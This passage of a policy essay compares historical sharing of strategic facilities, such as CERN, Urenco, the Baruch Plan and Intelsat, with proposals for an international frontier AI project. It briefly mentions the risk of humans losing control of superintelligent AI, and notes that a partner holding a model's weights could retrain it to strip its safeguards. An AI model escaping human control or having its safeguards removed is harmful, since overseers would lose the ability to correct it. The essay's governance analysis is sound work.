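Cost is the only condition that matches all nine outcomes without counting any "Partly" score as a match. Distance from military use matches six. The fusion laboratory of 1958 was about as far from military use as a strategic facility can be, but nobody built it. The space station with Russia and EuroHPC both went ahead, although militaries could use their technology immediately. Separability and containment each match six or seven outcomes, depending on how you count the "Partly" scores.

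Political gain fits the outcomes nearly as well as cost does. It matches all nine if "Partly" counts as a yes, and seven if it doesn't. The effects of the two conditions are hard to separate because they usually occurred together, but cost seems to give the leading state a reason to look for partners, while political gain seems to help determine which ones it picks. In 1993 the United States had a space station it could barely afford, and it chose Russia as a partner because it wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers busy.

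High cost alone does not lead states to share a facility when the sensitive part is central to it. France, for example, could not persuade its neighbours to help pay for a laser under military control. The best short rule these cases support is that a leader shares a facility if it wants to split the cost and can keep the most sensitive know-how from its partners by separating or containing it.

The awkward case is ITER, which the United States left in the 1990s and rejoined in 2003. The physics of the machine was the same, but Washington had changed its mind about whether a smaller reactor was worth a share of the price. Because that judgment could change within five years, it is not much use for forecasting over decades.

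Cost is also the easiest condition to score with hindsight, because an analyst can always conclude that a government that built something alone was willing to pay for it alone. The score is more reliable if it rests on evidence from before the decision. Such evidence exists for the space station, which the House of Representatives nearly cancelled shortly before the deal with Russia. The evidence is weaker for inertial fusion, since the United States never seriously offered to share the cost.

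### Predictions for other cases

The conditions come from these nine cases, so it is no surprise that they fit them. Other cases are a better test.

| Case | Leader wants to split the cost | Separable or contained | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | Withheld | Withheld |
| Urenco, 1970 | Yes | No | Withheld | Shared |
| US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | No | No | Withheld | Shared |
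| Teutates, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Shared | Shared |
| China in Galileo, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Shared | Shared |
| China in Galileo, from 2007 | No | Yes | Withheld | China excluded |

The rule gets four of the six right. Its two failures are more informative than most of its successes.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. His plan drew on the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which distinguished "safe" from "dangerous" activities. Under the terms in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence. CERN's founders later did the reverse, pooling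 a safe activity and leaving the dangerous one to national governments.

The United States had already paid for its bomb plants, so it had no cost to split with other states. The Baruch Plan also could not keep the know-how from spreading, because its proposed international authority was supposed to lead the world in atomic knowledge and have plants in many countries. Baruch conceded that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast". He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

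The plan failed, as the rule predicts. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. But the laggard turned down the leader's offer, whereas the relative-gains model assumes that a laggard will be glad to accept.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why the Soviet Union had little to gain from the Baruch Plan. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then walked away. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which the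 Americans could not accept.

It is also doubtful that the leader meant to share. In a 1946 document published by the US State Department, American officials reasoned that disclosing any atomic information would help other nations reach equality in atomic weapons sooner. Many of them expected the American monopoly to last for years. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet leaders did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more causes than were needed to produce the failure. Almost any theory would have predicted it, so the case is only weak evidence for the rule.

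### Urenco

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed at Almelo to enrich uranium together. They used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium atoms needed for reactor fuel from the heavier ones. The same machines can enrich uranium enough for a bomb, so the partners could not share a version limited to civilian use. They also shared their designs with one another. A British minister spoke in Hansard (1972) of the "pooling of gas centrifuge technology", which had begun the previous September.

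Britain was the only one of the three countries with nuclear weapons, so the rule predicts that it would have refused to share. Instead it helped set up two joint companies. According to Hansard (1969), one, headquartered in Britain, would own and run the plants, and the other, headquartered in Germany, would design and build them. The first plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands.

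The rule fails here because Britain had little to teach its partners. By about 1960, American experts had judged West Germany's centrifuge programme the most extensive and complete in the world, according to the National Security Archive. If Britain had refused to join, Germany would still have had its own centrifuges, and Britain would have had no say in what happened to them. Britain also had political reasons to agree. *Spinning into Europe* (2002) traces the project to Harold Wilson's efforts to join the Common Market, and argues that his government limited the partnership to these two partners to weaken France's leading role in Europe.

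The partners had formal rules to protect secrecy. The treaty text in the Tractatenblad (1970), the Dutch treaty series, refers to a common classification policy, and a joint commission had to approve any outsider who worked on the centrifuges. Despite these rules, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, gained access while working for FDO, a Dutch contractor of Urenco, from 1972 to 1975.

*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarizes a British government file, describes how Khan got access to the centrifuge designs. His clearance did not cover secret documents, but through a misunderstanding his employer gave him some to translate. He spent 16 days on details of the German centrifuge and took papers home, where his wife helped with the translation. Nobody had told the joint commission about him, and a security officer later had to retire because of it. The file gives only the British view,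 and Britain had an interest in blaming the Dutch, but Pakistan undoubtedly used the designs in a secret enrichment programme.

The relative-gains model covers only what partners learn from one another, so it misses leaks to outsiders such as Khan's theft. That was the worst spillover from Urenco, and it went to a non-member through a member's carelessness. Centrifuges are also unusually easy to copy once someone knows how. According to an account cited by the National Security Archive, an earlier American team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the technology, make all the parts and run a working group of machines.

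Urenco's owners were more careful with France, which had no centrifuge of its own ready for commercial use when it asked to buy in. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes an arrangement that keeps the know-how in a separate company, which France joined under a 2005 treaty. A trade press report reposted by the campaign group Sortir du nucléaire called the planned French plant a "black box" because its French owner would run the centrifuges without access to their sensitive design information. By contrast, the three governments had pooled their designs with one another in 1970, when each already had centrifuges.

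### Warhead work between allies

Britain and the United States had been allies in NATO since 1949, but in July 1956 the British defence minister told Parliament that American law excluded the design and manufacture of atomic weapons from their exchanges (Hansard, 1956). Two years later the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which covers those subjects. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country.

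The United States and Britain exchanged information and materials but did not set up a common facility. The exchange is still a hard test for the rule, because a state that hands over warhead designs exposes more than most partners in a pooled project do. The United States did not need British money, and nothing about the designs was separable or contained, so the rule predicts a refusal.

The alliance was the same in 1956 and 1958, so it cannot explain the change. Britain had tested a thermonuclear device in the meantime. The preamble to the 1958 agreement, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), cites both countries' "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" as one reason for the agreement. Each government sends the other the design information it considers necessary to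 improve the other's weapons, but neither may transfer a complete weapon.

American help depended on Britain staying useful. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a 1987 British memo saying that the United States withdrew support from "all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing. The article argues that politics now matters more than technical credibility. The most recent amendment to the Mutual Defense Agreement partly supports that view. It removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, which the two governments had had to keep extending, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

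Britain and France cooperate more cautiously on warheads. Under the Teutates treaty of November 2010, they share the EPURE laboratory at Valduc in eastern France. Experimenters there use ordinary explosives to crush materials found in warheads, sometimes including small amounts of plutonium, and photograph the result with X-ray flashes lasting 60 billionths of a second. Neither country tests warheads any more, so both need these pictures to check their weapons simulations. According to *10 Years of Cooperation Between France and the UK*, a brochure from the French atomic energy commission and the British defence ministry, a joint study found that one facility would meet both countries' needs and cost less than two.

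Teutates depends on containment because the facility's whole purpose is military. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2012) gives each country its own area in the building, which only its own staff operate. Each country conducts its trials "without scrutiny" from the other and takes its own waste home. Mixed teams run the X-ray machines, and the two governments have split the joint costs equally since 2015. According to CEA, even the French safety manager needs British agreement and a British escort to inspect the British rooms.

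The rule holds here. States can share equipment for warhead research, despite what the history of weapons computing might suggest, if each can keep its own experiments private. Britain and France could probably partition a supercomputer similarly, but each can afford its own. Their partnership has since grown closer. In July 2025 the two governments signed the Northwood Declaration, which created a steering group for nuclear policy, capability and operations. The group first met that December, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025).

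### China in and out of Galileo

The European Union wanted its own satellite navigation system because GPS belonged to the US military. In October 2003 it admitted China to the project, Galileo, and China promised €200 million. At the time, the Union hoped private investors and foreign partners would cover much of the cost. It could also keep China out of the sensitive part, an encrypted service for European governments. Some European leaders saw a political gain in working with China independently of the United States. The rule correctly predicts that Europe would share.

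By 2008 China had no real part in the programme. The private consortium had collapsed in 2007, and the Union had decided to pay for the satellites from public funds and now reserved the sensitive contracts for European companies. The rule predicts that the Union would exclude China once it no longer had costs to split with a partner.

The change in Galileo's funding cannot be the whole reason, because China had already lost its seat at the end of 2006, when a new European agency took over from the body it had joined. American officials had warned from the start that Chinese forces might benefit. China was also losing interest. In April 2007 it launched the first satellite of an improved navigation system of its own, BeiDou, designed to use frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted service. BeiDou has covered the whole world since 2020.

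### A condition missing from the list

In both exceptions to the rule, the partner already had most of the know-how. West Germany had centrifuges before Urenco, and Britain had a hydrogen bomb before the Americans showed it their designs. The spillover from sharing was therefore small, however dangerous the technology was. The same was true of Russia and the space station. Lieshout's criticism of Grieco supports the same conclusion.

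Where nothing protects the know-how, leaders seem to share only with a partner that is both capable and friendly. Russia knows as much about warheads as Britain does, but the United States does not send Russia designs. The revised rule fits all six test cases, but two of them fit only because the rule was changed after the fact, so it would need to be tested on new cases.

### What the comparison cannot settle

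Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of those combinations. The cases are also not independent. The accelerators and the reactor at CERN were part of one decision, the two rows on the space station cover the same facility, and many of the same governments appear throughout. Political gain would come out ahead if two or three cases were given different but reasonable scores on cost.

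Projects that never began are a more serious problem. The fusion laboratory of 1958 left a record because a study group met about it. Governments presumably dropped other ideas after one conversation in a ministry, and historians have little reason to look for them. All four projects in the first table that met the rule went ahead. If governments had quietly dropped ten others that also met it, only 4 in 14, or about 29 percent, would have gone ahead. The rule would then describe what sharing requires but would be of little help in predicting when it happens.

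The most obvious rival explanation, that states share with allies and withhold from everyone else, fits only three of the nine cases in the first table: CERN's accelerators, EuroHPC and the exclusion of China. Allies failed to agree on the reactor and the fusion laboratory, and the United States kept its laser and computer work from most of its allies, while ITER and the station include rivals. Alliances better explain how much partners show each other once they have decided to cooperate, since no government has given a rival what the United States gives Britain.

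Scientists' networks explain where many proposals came from, but they don't seem to determine how ministers responded. Physicists promoted CERN before most governments had heard of it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants whose work became the basis of Baruch's plan. Yet CERN's own managers, who had contacts throughout European physics, could not get a fusion laboratory built in 1958.

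A leading state may also share in order to steer other countries' research. Krige reads American support for CERN partly as an attempt to do this, and payments to Russian rocket engineers had the same purpose. This motive is hard to test separately from political gain because the two overlap so much. But if steering were the main motive, the United States should have wanted China aboard the space station, because China's programme was the one it had most reason to influence. Congress kept China out, which suggests that it feared what China would learn more than it valued influencing China's programme.

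## How frontier AI compares on those conditions

On the five conditions, frontier AI looks much like weapons computing, which no nuclear power is known to have shared. The table scores three possible partnerships. The third partnership has no leader in the strict sense, so its scores are for the members that would pay the most.

| Partnership | Separable | Far from military use | Leader wants to split the cost | Know-how contained | Political gain |
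|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States with allies | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| United States with China | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Countries behind the frontier | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

In most of the historical cases, a leader shared when it wanted to split the cost and could protect its most sensitive know-how. For AI, the United States meets neither condition, whoever the partner is. Countries behind the frontier do want to split the cost, and they have less know-how to protect from one another.

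### Who pays

Frontier AI is expensive enough to make most governments look for partners. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it would cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it, so members of a partnership can divide that cost as they would the fixed price of a particle accelerator.

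In the United States, companies pay for frontier AI infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it would spend more in a year than Europe's entire contribution to ITER. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

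The saving from sharing, C/2 in the earlier test, is therefore close to zero for the American government. It also doesn't own the models, so it would have to buy them or get the companies to take part before it could pool them with another state. The founders of CERN and ITER didn't have to do this.

This could change. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so it is counting on a great deal of growth. If investors lost confidence, the US government might have to decide whether to pay for frontier AI itself, and partners would then look more attractive.

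Countries with little compute are already in that position. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate who has acquired AI chips, since nearly all advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports very different national shares, which the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gave at a forum in September. Wu was probably counting ordinary computing as well as AI.

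| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | AI compute in 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| 何, from Epoch AI | AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Li, from Wu | Global computing capacity in 2026 | 46% | 21% |

China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of total AI computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The American share of newly acquired AI compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still widening. The European Union had only about 5 percent of AI compute in 2025, split among 27 countries.

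The United States depends on Taiwan to package its chips, but it can buy them without giving their makers a say in how American companies use them. In 1993, it needed a Russian crew module and engines for a space station it could barely afford, which gave Russia much more bargaining power than the chipmakers have now.

### One model for many uses

Developers cannot simply leave military capabilities out of a frontier model the way CERN's founders left out the reactor, which was a different machine from the accelerator. A frontier model learns to write software, do mathematics and find security flaws in the same training, and each skill helps with the others.

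On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public. But codebreakers look for this kind of flaw, so frontier AI does not meet the condition of being ten years from military use.

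Frontier AI companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards separate civilian from military use when someone asks the model for help. They can work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but a partner with a copy of the weights could remove them by retraining the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings to the US government first, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. The US government briefed at least one ally. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The United States also shares warhead designs with Britain, so this fits the pattern of sharing unprotected know-how only with a capable ally.

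Secrecy may not protect the findings for long. The companies pointed out that the weaknesses have always existed and that "American labs are not the only research labs". Officials at the 1948 declassification conference had made a similar argument about scientific facts that a competent enemy could discover on its own. In the meantime, defenders can replace the vulnerable systems, and both companies plan to finish doing so in the first half of 2027.

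The US government had already begun to treat AI models as strategic goods. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. These measures applied to the models companies make, whereas earlier controls had covered chips and supercomputers.

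The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, so it is weak evidence of a settled policy of withholding. But it showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a model they relied on. It gave other governments a reason to want a share in a model of their own, though it did little to suggest that the United States would provide one.

### What partners could learn

Astronauts can live in a Russian module for months without learning how to build its engines. Sharing access to an AI model protects the underlying technology less, because an outsider who only uses the model can learn something from it that helps build another.

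The most direct leak would be a copy of the model's weights, which would work as well as the original. A joint project could keep the weights on guarded computers and let members send in questions, much as EuroHPC's operators control who runs what on their machines. This would make the weights harder to steal, but it would not prevent distillation, in which a developer without access to the weights sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own weaker model to give similar answers.

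In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

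This disagreement affects how much the United States would lose by sharing. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, stricter control of access could widen the American lead, and a partnership would give that lead away. If Chinese developers would have come close without it, sharing would teach them less. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and the American official had an obvious reason to blame copying.

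Research methods are probably the hardest thing to contain, because the people who know them can change jobs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff saw that evidence, so outsiders can inspect sensitive research under a promise of confidentiality. But engineers in a joint project would have to work with such methods every day, and could use them again after returning to their own countries.

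### Whether frontier AI needs huge machines

Many arguments for international AI projects assume that frontier models need enormous computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases the case for a joint project led by the United States on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". If more compute keeps making models better, the best models will need so many chips that few companies or countries can pay for them alone. Governments can also easily detect such large computing sites, and can control the supply of chips because many of the steps in making them each depend on only one to three companies worldwide.

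OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Belfield thought a training run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. But he added that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, because developers could do more with fewer chips.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If training compute had grown steadily from GPT-4's level to Belfield's figure for 2030, it would have reached about 10^27 operations by 2026, at least ten times what most of those Claude models used.

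An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and might manage 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. EuroHPC's JUPITER has 24,000 chips of the same generation and could in principle do it in about four months. Europe's main shortage for such a model is therefore knowledge of how to use the machine as efficiently as Anthropic does, rather than the machine itself.

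A run of that size is also harder to notice than the ones Belfield had in mind. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 giant AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or nearly 200,000 each on average. Training a typical 2026 Claude model would use about a sixth of one such site. Liang also estimates that these sites hold only 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, so an inspector who watched all of them would miss most of it.

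Anthropic's disclosure is fairly credible because it worked against the company's interests. Co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that publishing the information had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although this would probably bring more of its own models under regulation.

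However, the claim covers "most" models, and perhaps not the strongest. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user who started it called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the effect on the agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

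Training a finished model is also only part of the work. Researchers have to try out many ideas to find the few that help, and each trial uses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

In this model, a developer with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of its compute makes progress about 35 percent as fast, since 0.1^0.45 is about 0.35. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in compute for experiments. The model's exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

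Belfield's premise applies better to a whole research programme than to a single model. Staying at the frontier still takes huge data centres, which gives countries with little compute a reason to pool it. But someone who has learned the leader's methods can train a strong model with much less compute. This makes know-how more valuable relative to hardware, and the leader more reluctant to share.

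### A common danger and a common fear

Cost and secrecy count against sharing, but racing alone may endanger the leader too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat by the rival, in war, or in people losing control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Loss of control would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

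The relative-gains test can include this danger. Let d be what each state gains because a joint project makes such a disaster less likely. Both states receive it, as they do the extra progress p from openness, so the gap between them stays at s. With almost no cost to split, the American government would share if

d + p > k·s

If k = 2 and p = 0, a reduction in danger worth 6 to each state makes a spillover of up to 3 acceptable.

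Only the danger that pooling itself removes belongs in d. If two governments could reduce the risk as much by agreeing to limit training, they would not need to build anything together. The size of d also depends on the partner. A project between the United States and its allies would not end the race with China and might speed it up, so d could be small or negative. A project with China could end the race, but the United States worries more about the gap with China than with any other partner. The Baruch Plan failed even though nuclear war threatened everyone in 1946.

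The fear that one state will dominate affects leaders and laggards differently. Some analysts believe that the first country to build superhuman AI could gain a decisive advantage over all others. A laggard that believes this has good reason to ask for a seat in a joint project, while a leader that believes it will hesitate to offer one. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called AI a critical strategic contest with China and predicted that the United States will have 80 percent of global computing power by 2028.

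A leader that is unsure of winning should find sharing more attractive, because a joint project guarantees it something if its rival pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues stress that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. They also point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Such disagreement can help a deal if both sides fear losing, but prevent one if both expect to win.

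The advantage might also be smaller than governments fear. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon for the view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superhuman AI. If so, the leading state would risk less by sharing, though states that are behind would also have less reason to insist on joining.

### Months instead of decades

ITER's members spent 18 months deadlocked over a site, signed their treaty in 2006, and aim to begin research in the mid-2030s. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the computing capacity available worldwide for AI has doubled about every seven months since 2022. At that rate, capacity would have grown almost sixfold during the ITER deadlock, and a facility planned at the start of the talks would have been too small by the end.

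Anthropic is improving its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. CERN took more than six years to get from a signed convention to its main accelerator. Even if superintelligence takes several times longer than the extrapolation suggests, a project that took as long as CERN could arrive too late to matter.

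Speed also affects how much the leader gives up by sharing. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models with freely available weights were only about three months behind the best closed models in some capabilities, and more than six months behind overall. If a partner would catch up that soon anyway, the leader loses only a few months' lead. Few governments would have worried about so short a lead in accelerator physics, but it may matter a great deal in AI, because whoever has the better model can use it to build the next one sooner.

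A joint AI project would face fewer technical delays than ITER, whose members had to invent much of the machine. It could buy chips and data centres from established suppliers, as EuroHPC does, so most of the delay would come from negotiation. Fearon expected partners to bargain hardest over arrangements meant to last for decades. Members of an AI project would know their first computers would be outdated within a few years, so they would have less to lose by accepting a poor share of the first contracts. They would not have this reason to compromise if they thought the first model would determine who led from then on.

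## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project that includes the United States

The United States has the strongest models and most of the world's AI compute, so any joint project that included it would start at the frontier. Researchers have proposed several such projects, which differ mainly in whether they would admit China and how much control the United States would give up.

### One laboratory for the whole world

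Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work as well as people.) Member states would ban anyone outside the laboratory from training models with more than a set amount of computation, and cloud computing companies would enforce the ban. The laboratory could be in a neutral country such as Singapore. The United States and China could champion it, and every other state could join.

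Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training to 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. About 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in three months, so inspectors would have to monitor many modest computer rooms as well as large data centers. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that admitting more states makes secrets harder to keep. Under their plan, any state could join the ban and share in the benefits, such as new medicines, but only carefully chosen scientists would do the most advanced research. They would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. A government that wanted its returning scientists' knowledge could decline to enforce that promise. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would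 agree to any of this.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also argues for merging frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project, which he calls "CERN for AI". Belfield objects to that comparison. In his view, CERN, ITER and the space station could include adversaries because they had no significant military uses, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset that a partner could steal. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable".

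Belfield's premise fits CERN and ITER better than the space station, which relies on rockets closely related to long-range missiles. But Russia already had such missiles, and each side could keep its designs secret from the other, which is much harder with AI.

The best reply to Belfield is that the alternative to sharing, a race with China, is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race could encourage both sides to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. It could also leave them so unsure of the balance of power that both entered a war expecting to win. A joint project with China might therefore be worth its spillover, but only if it greatly reduced these dangers. If the United States has k = 2 towards China and k = 0.5 towards its allies, the same spillover needs four times as much benefit to justify it in a project with China as in one with allies.

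However, most of that benefit would come from the ban on other training, which Washington and Beijing could agree on without building a laboratory together. Belfield wants monitoring agreements with adversaries but would not make them members. His argument that a joint laboratory is infeasible is therefore stronger than his argument that it is undesirable, which depends on whether such agreements would work without one.

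### The F-35 as a model

Belfield would limit membership to the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, on the model of the F-35 fighter programme. Partners in that programme, such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, fall into three tiers. Those that pay more receive more technology, can bid for more of the work and get their aircraft sooner. A private company, Lockheed Martin, leads the manufacturing.

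The United States kept tight control of the F-35 programme. In 2009 American officials said they would withhold the aircraft's software source code from every partner, including Britain, the only one in the top tier. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, which made parts for the aircraft, from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

Belfield's AI partnership would begin with a pilot project. Governments would order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers would already have claimed the current one, and use them to train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would buy each new generation of chips, every year or two. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership. Private developers would then have a strong reason to join, though no law would stop them from training models on their own.

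The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Partners could use the models remotely, or a licensed company or agency in each country could receive a copy of the weights. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. Unlike fuel, though, weights can be copied, and a licensee could retrain the copied model for other purposes.

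Belfield considered several voting systems and found that each risked deadlock or let partners outvote the United States. He therefore expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The United States would give up little under this design, but its allies would pay for a project they could not direct. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

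### What Intelsat shared

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers the precedent of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), in which the allies had votes. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

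In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite communications network with other countries. The United States could have built one alone, because it led the technology and COMSAT's first share sale raised $200 million from investors who wanted to buy more. But the US government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that would mainly serve rich countries.

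In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use. The United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as the budget or launches, an additional 8.5 percent was enough, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

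Members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all the project's inventions and technical data. Their companies got contracts in proportion to what each country had invested, but only if their bids were competitive on price and quality. The United States did not share the rockets that launched the satellites, and armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications.

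Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 under American control. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

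Intelsat is another exception to the rule that leaders share when they want to split the cost and can protect their most sensitive know-how. The United States protected its rocket technology and did not need its partners' money, but it needed their cooperation. A satellite telephone call requires a ground station at each end, and other governments had to permit the stations and agree on radio frequencies. With Intelsat, then, the leader shared for political reasons in a field where it could not provide the service alone. An American company, by contrast, can train an AI model without any foreign government's help, as long as it can buy the chips.

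### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this precedent. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

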